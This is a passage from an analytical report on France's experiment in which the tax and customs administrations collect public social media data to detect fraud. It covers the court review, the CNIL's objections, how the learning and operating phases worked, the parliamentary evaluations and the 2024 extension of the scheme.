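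The court first held that, as a matter of form, the interior minister did not need to countersign the decree because the minister had no measures to take to carry it out. The association's substantive argument was that the decree authorised a "generalised and undifferentiated" collection of whatever was on the platforms, before anyone had decided which data were relevant. According to CIAT, the court rejected this argument for both the learning and operating phases. It relied on the bans on special accounts, facial recognition and the use of comments, and on the rapid deletion of sensitive or irrelevant data. It also noted that in the operating phase the administrations could collect only data matching indicators from the learning phase, after officials had removed any indicators that would involve sensitive data.

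This does not contradict the Constitutional Council's description of the collection under article 154 as indiscriminate, because the Council was reviewing the power that Parliament had granted, while the Conseil d'État was reviewing a decree that used only part of it. The decree was narrower than the article, partly because of the Constitutional Council's definitions and the CNIL's objections to the draft.

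The court's reasoning is most convincing for false foreign residence. In those cases, the tax administration starts with a list of people it already has reason to doubt and then looks for their posts, which is close to the targeted investigation that the CNIL had contrasted with mass collection. The reasoning is less convincing for hidden activity, where the purpose is to find people the administration does not know. To find private users who post too many advertisements in a day, a program has to examine the advertisements of many users who do not, even if the administration keeps only the accounts that match.

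## How did the experiment work, what did it find, and what became of it?

The implementing decree split the experiment into a learning phase and an operating phase. In 2019 the CNIL had expected the learning phase to need a large volume of data, because the algorithms were supposed to derive the signs of fraud from it. When the CNIL reviewed the draft decree in December 2020, the ministry was planning a much smaller learning phase.

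### The learning phase

The DGFiP would work from samples it had already selected, with about a hundred firms for hidden activity and about ten people for false foreign residence. Customs gave no number but committed to collecting only what it strictly needed, and only from pages connected with tobacco. Within these samples, the administrations could gather text, photographs, sound, video and live broadcasts.

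In this phase, the administrations had to build tools to identify the person behind an account, work out a location and delete data they were not allowed to keep. They also had to develop fraud indicators, which algorithms would propose and officials would check. When the phase ended, they had to delete all the personal data. They could not use the phase to target anyone or to pass information to auditors.

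For this phase, at least, the design largely met the CNIL's objection to collecting data on everyone first. It is less clear how much anyone could learn from such small samples. Ten people may be enough to check that a program can distinguish Lyon from Lisbon, but not to establish what the posts of false non-residents have in common. A hundred firms is a better sample, but an indicator of undeclared trading won't help much if it also flags ordinary people selling old belongings, and the CNIL mentions no comparison group of ordinary users in its description of the samples.

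### Why the CNIL wanted two sets of rules

The ministry planned to apply only the 2016 directive on crime to the whole experiment. The CNIL thought the learning phase belonged under the GDPR instead, because its immediate purpose was to develop tools and indicators, nobody would be a target, and all the data would be deleted at the end. The directive applied to the operating phase, which was directly aimed at finding tax and customs offences. The ministry agreed to change the draft.

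This matters to the people whose data the administrations collect, because the directive gives states more room to withhold information from them when disclosure would interfere with an investigation. There is no investigation to protect while officials are only building a tool.

The CNIL requested a separate decree on the operating phase because of the same division. It accepted that the data collected in that phase could be proportionate if the indicators proved reasonable and effective, but it could not judge this from a decree written before the indicators existed. A second decree would have let the CNIL review the finished indicators before the administrations used them. The government issued a single decree, which left the two evaluations as the main opportunity for outsiders to examine the working system.

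### From an advertisement to a possible audit

An invented case shows how the operating phase was meant to work. Marc repairs cars in a yard outside Lyon. He has never registered a business, and he advertises on an online marketplace that anyone can read without an account.

One Saturday Marc posts twelve advertisements for brake and clutch repairs. Suppose the learning phase has produced two indicators, one for private users who post more than ten advertisements of one kind in a day and one for certain trade keywords. Marc's account matches both, so the DGFiP's program collects the advertisements, his account name and his telephone number. If a photograph reveals his religion, the DGFiP has five working days to delete it. It has thirty days to delete an advertisement that does not help to establish an offence, such as one for a pram.

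The DGFiP would next send data to CFVR, its existing data-mining system. The tax administration told the CNIL that it would transfer only a table listing account references and the indicators present for each, not the advertisements themselves. The draft decree called this step a "reconciliation" of data, but the CNIL pointed out that it was a transfer followed by a comparison inside CFVR, and the ministry agreed to make that clear. Customs planned to send more to its own risk-analysis system. It would transfer the data that matched its indicators, excluding sensitive or irrelevant material, and then use that data to select cases by score.

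CFVR now has to connect Marc's account to a taxpayer. Accounts do not come with tax numbers, but the DGFiP has a tool that assigns tax identifiers to outside records, even when the names do not exactly match its own. *Rapport d'information sur l'usage des nouvelles technologies dans le contrôle fiscal* (Leduc, 2024), a report for the Assembly's finance committee, describes how it works. The tool might still fail if Marc used a nickname and a prepaid telephone. If the comparison leads to a registered garage that files normal returns, the lead should end there. If it finds only an employee with no declared business, Marc may be running a hidden activity.

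An official then has to assess the case. For data mining in general, the central office sends lists of files to the audit services every quarter, and local teams sort through them using what they know about the area. They might discover that Marc registered last week, or that the telephone number belongs to someone else. They can open an audit only if they still suspect him, and he can defend himself during it. The Conseil constitutionnel notes in its commentary that data used in those proceedings can remain on file until the proceedings finish, even if the experiment has ended by then.

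Sending only the table to CFVR is good for privacy, because fewer officials see what Marc wrote. But it makes the human check a little harder, because an official who learns that two indicators are present still has to go back to the advertisements to see whether the indicators mean anything, and Marc may have taken the advertisements down.

### What the administrations did

The implementing decree appeared in the official journal on 13 February 2021, according to Service-Public.fr's *Data from platforms and social networks can be used* (2021). It is unclear when either administration moved from the learning phase to the operating phase.

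If the experiment's three years ran from then, the first evaluation was due by about August 2022 and the final report by about August 2023, just before Parliament began work on the 2024 finance bill. No published copy of either has been found. The government may still have delivered them, since article 154 required it to send them to Parliament and the CNIL but not to publish them. A deputy submitted a written question about the experiment in March 2022, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended.

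The best public accounts of the results are therefore brief passages in two parliamentary reports on wider subjects. In *L'IA et l'avenir du service public*, the senators Rambaud and Vermeillet list hairdressing, building work, car sales and furnished lettings as the kinds of undeclared work that the collection could reveal. They found that the DGFiP collected a limited amount of data and analysed it with "simple" cross-checks, without artificial intelligence. The rule against collecting content that requires registration to view also kept the DGFiP off platforms such as Facebook.

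This cross-check is much simpler than the self-learning algorithms that Parliament debated in 2019. A person can follow it, which weakens La Quadrature du Net's argument that officials would be unable to understand the alerts. The system is also less likely to have found patterns that a tax inspector would have missed.

At Customs, the senators found that Cyberdouane, a unit specialising in online fraud, was testing a web-scraping tool to detect tobacco trafficking on sales sites. The tool used fixed rules and statistics, except for ready-made components such as image recognition to spot cigarettes. Three years after the decree, Customs was still testing and still working on tobacco, the product it had planned to start with, though it may have done other work that the senators did not mention.

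Leduc reports that the search for hidden activity was often unfruitful because follow-up checks showed that the businesses existed but were not filing returns. The government had wanted to find unknown traders, but these businesses were already on record, and the tax administration can look for them by comparing its own lists of businesses and returns. For a similar reason, the Constitutional Council had struck out failure to file after a formal notice.

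Her remark also suggests that the DGFiP reached the operating phase for hidden activity, since officials checked some of the businesses. But she gives no number of cases, and because she says only "often", some of the discoveries may have been real. She also attributes part of the difficulty to the ban on using content behind registration. A supporter of the scheme could reasonably conclude that the first experiment was too narrow to be a fair test.

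There is even less information about false foreign residence, the fraud that Darmanin had put first in 2019. *Lutte contre l'évasion fiscale et la fraude* (2026), an annex to the 2026 finance bill by the ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics, describes these cases as requiring long and complex investigations and notes that the 2025 finance law gave the administration ten years to reassess the taxpayers concerned. The passage does not mention social media, although it would have been an obvious place to do so if public posts had made these cases much easier to prove.

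The CNIL had wanted the evaluations to include nine items. The parliamentary accounts partially describe the technique and give a partial conclusion about one offence. They do not list the websites or give the algorithms' settings, the amount of money the experiment brought in or the number of people who exercised their data protection rights.

The cost is also unknown. Leduc puts the whole CFVR project at €34.5 million but gives no separate figure for social media data. She recommended that the DGFiP evaluate the costs and financial results of data mining since 2014, so the lack of a proper account was not limited to this experiment.

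### The second experiment

Parliament widened the power anyway through article 112 of the 2024 finance law, no. 2023-1322 of 29 December 2023, which amended article 154 and began what both Leduc and the ministry call a second experiment. The Constitutional Council had required Parliament to take the evaluation into account before making the system permanent, but this condition did not yet apply because the new version was still an experiment.

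Rambaud and Vermeillet explain that one change in the law lifted the restriction that had kept the DGFiP off platforms requiring an account. This gave the ministry much of what the CNIL had refused to accept in 2020. Parliament was entitled to change the wording that the Council had interpreted. But the Council approved a scheme without this access in 2019, so its decision is weaker support for the wider version.

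The other change allowed the administration to look for under-declared takings too, which restored an important part of what the deputies had cut from the list of offences in 2019.

This also shifted the DGFiP's search from people like Marc, who were unknown to it as traders, to businesses that had filed a return but understated their takings. The ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics explains that the second experiment can identify businesses whose intense social media activity contradicts their declared turnover. In the annex to the 2026 bill, it reported that the DGFiP had launched the first data collection campaigns, but gave no results.

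The new target suits data mining better, because there is a declared figure to compare with social media activity. But that activity is a poor measure of sales. A hairdresser with thousands of followers who posts videos every day may be fully booked, or may be posting so often because they have too few clients. Social media activity can still justify a closer look at a business's accounts.

For some of these businesses, the DGFiP also has reported income, which is much better evidence than the number of advertisements they post. It receives the turnover that small traders declare to the social security contributions agency, URSSAF. Since January 2024, European tax administrations have also exchanged bulk data on what sellers earn through online platforms, under the DAC 7 directive. The ministry identifies a gap in this reporting, though, because social networks and influencers send customers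 to independent shopping sites, where no platform reports the sales. This gap is probably the best remaining reason to look for undeclared trade on social networks.

The 2024 finance bill also dealt with a power separate from article 154. It allows specially authorised tax officers to investigate online under a pseudonym and take part in electronic exchanges, for instance by writing to a seller to ask for a price. The article 154 programs collect content from many accounts without contacting anyone, and the 2021 decree prohibited the use of assumed identities for that purpose.

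At one stage the bill limited the pseudonym power to a three-year experiment as well. In *Amendement n° CF551*, Cazeneuve proposed removing the time limit and the accompanying report to Parliament. He argued that the power was for the most serious tax frauds and noted that the bill had originally made it permanent. The finance committee adopted his amendment.

### How much audit selection now depends on data mining

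The DGFiP's wider use of data mining has grown quickly. Feld (2026), in *Les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques*, another report for the Assembly's finance committee, gives the share of audits selected in this way:

| Year | Businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13.9% | No figure |
| 2021 | 44.9% | Nearly 30% |
| 2023 | 56% | 40.3% |
| 2025 | 57.3% | 63.1% |

Social media data can't explain much of this growth. The share for businesses had already reached 44.9% in the year of the implementing decree, and it barely changed after the second experiment began. The ministry confirms that data collected under article 154 are used in this work, along with platform income data, international exchanges and information bought from private companies. It doesn't say how many audits each source produces. Feld does not mention social media data in her discussion of audit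 selection.

The money is equally hard to attribute. According to DGFiP's *Bilan du contrôle fiscal 2025* (2026), data mining recovered €2.8 billion in 2025, but that figure covers every source. Feld also reports that audits selected by data mining brought in an average of €3,473 each in tax and penalties in 2023, against €16,676 for audits that local officials selected. This comparison may understate the value of data mining, which tends to pick out simpler cases that could take less time. Nobody can check this because the DGFiP does not record the hours spent on each audit.

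### Its status in December 2026

It is unclear whether the second experiment is still legally in force in December 2026. The DGFiP's current public notice describes the collection, but a notice can stay up after the legal authority for it has expired. The first twenty articles of the new anti-fraud law, the Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *Loi no 2026-534 du 25 juin 2026* (2026), include the main provisions on sharing information between administrations, and none of them amends article 154. A later article of that law, or the finance law for 2026, may have extended the experiment, made it permanent or let it end.

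The June law affects people like Marc in another way, because the tax administration must now send the details of anyone it finds running a hidden activity to the body that keeps the national business register, so that it can register them. The law also requires the finance ministry to publish an annual evaluation of the amount of fraud and how it is changing, with a detailed account of its methods, and to send the results to Parliament by 30 June. That evaluation covers tax, customs and social security fraud as a whole, and the ministry does not have to report separately on what social media data contribute.
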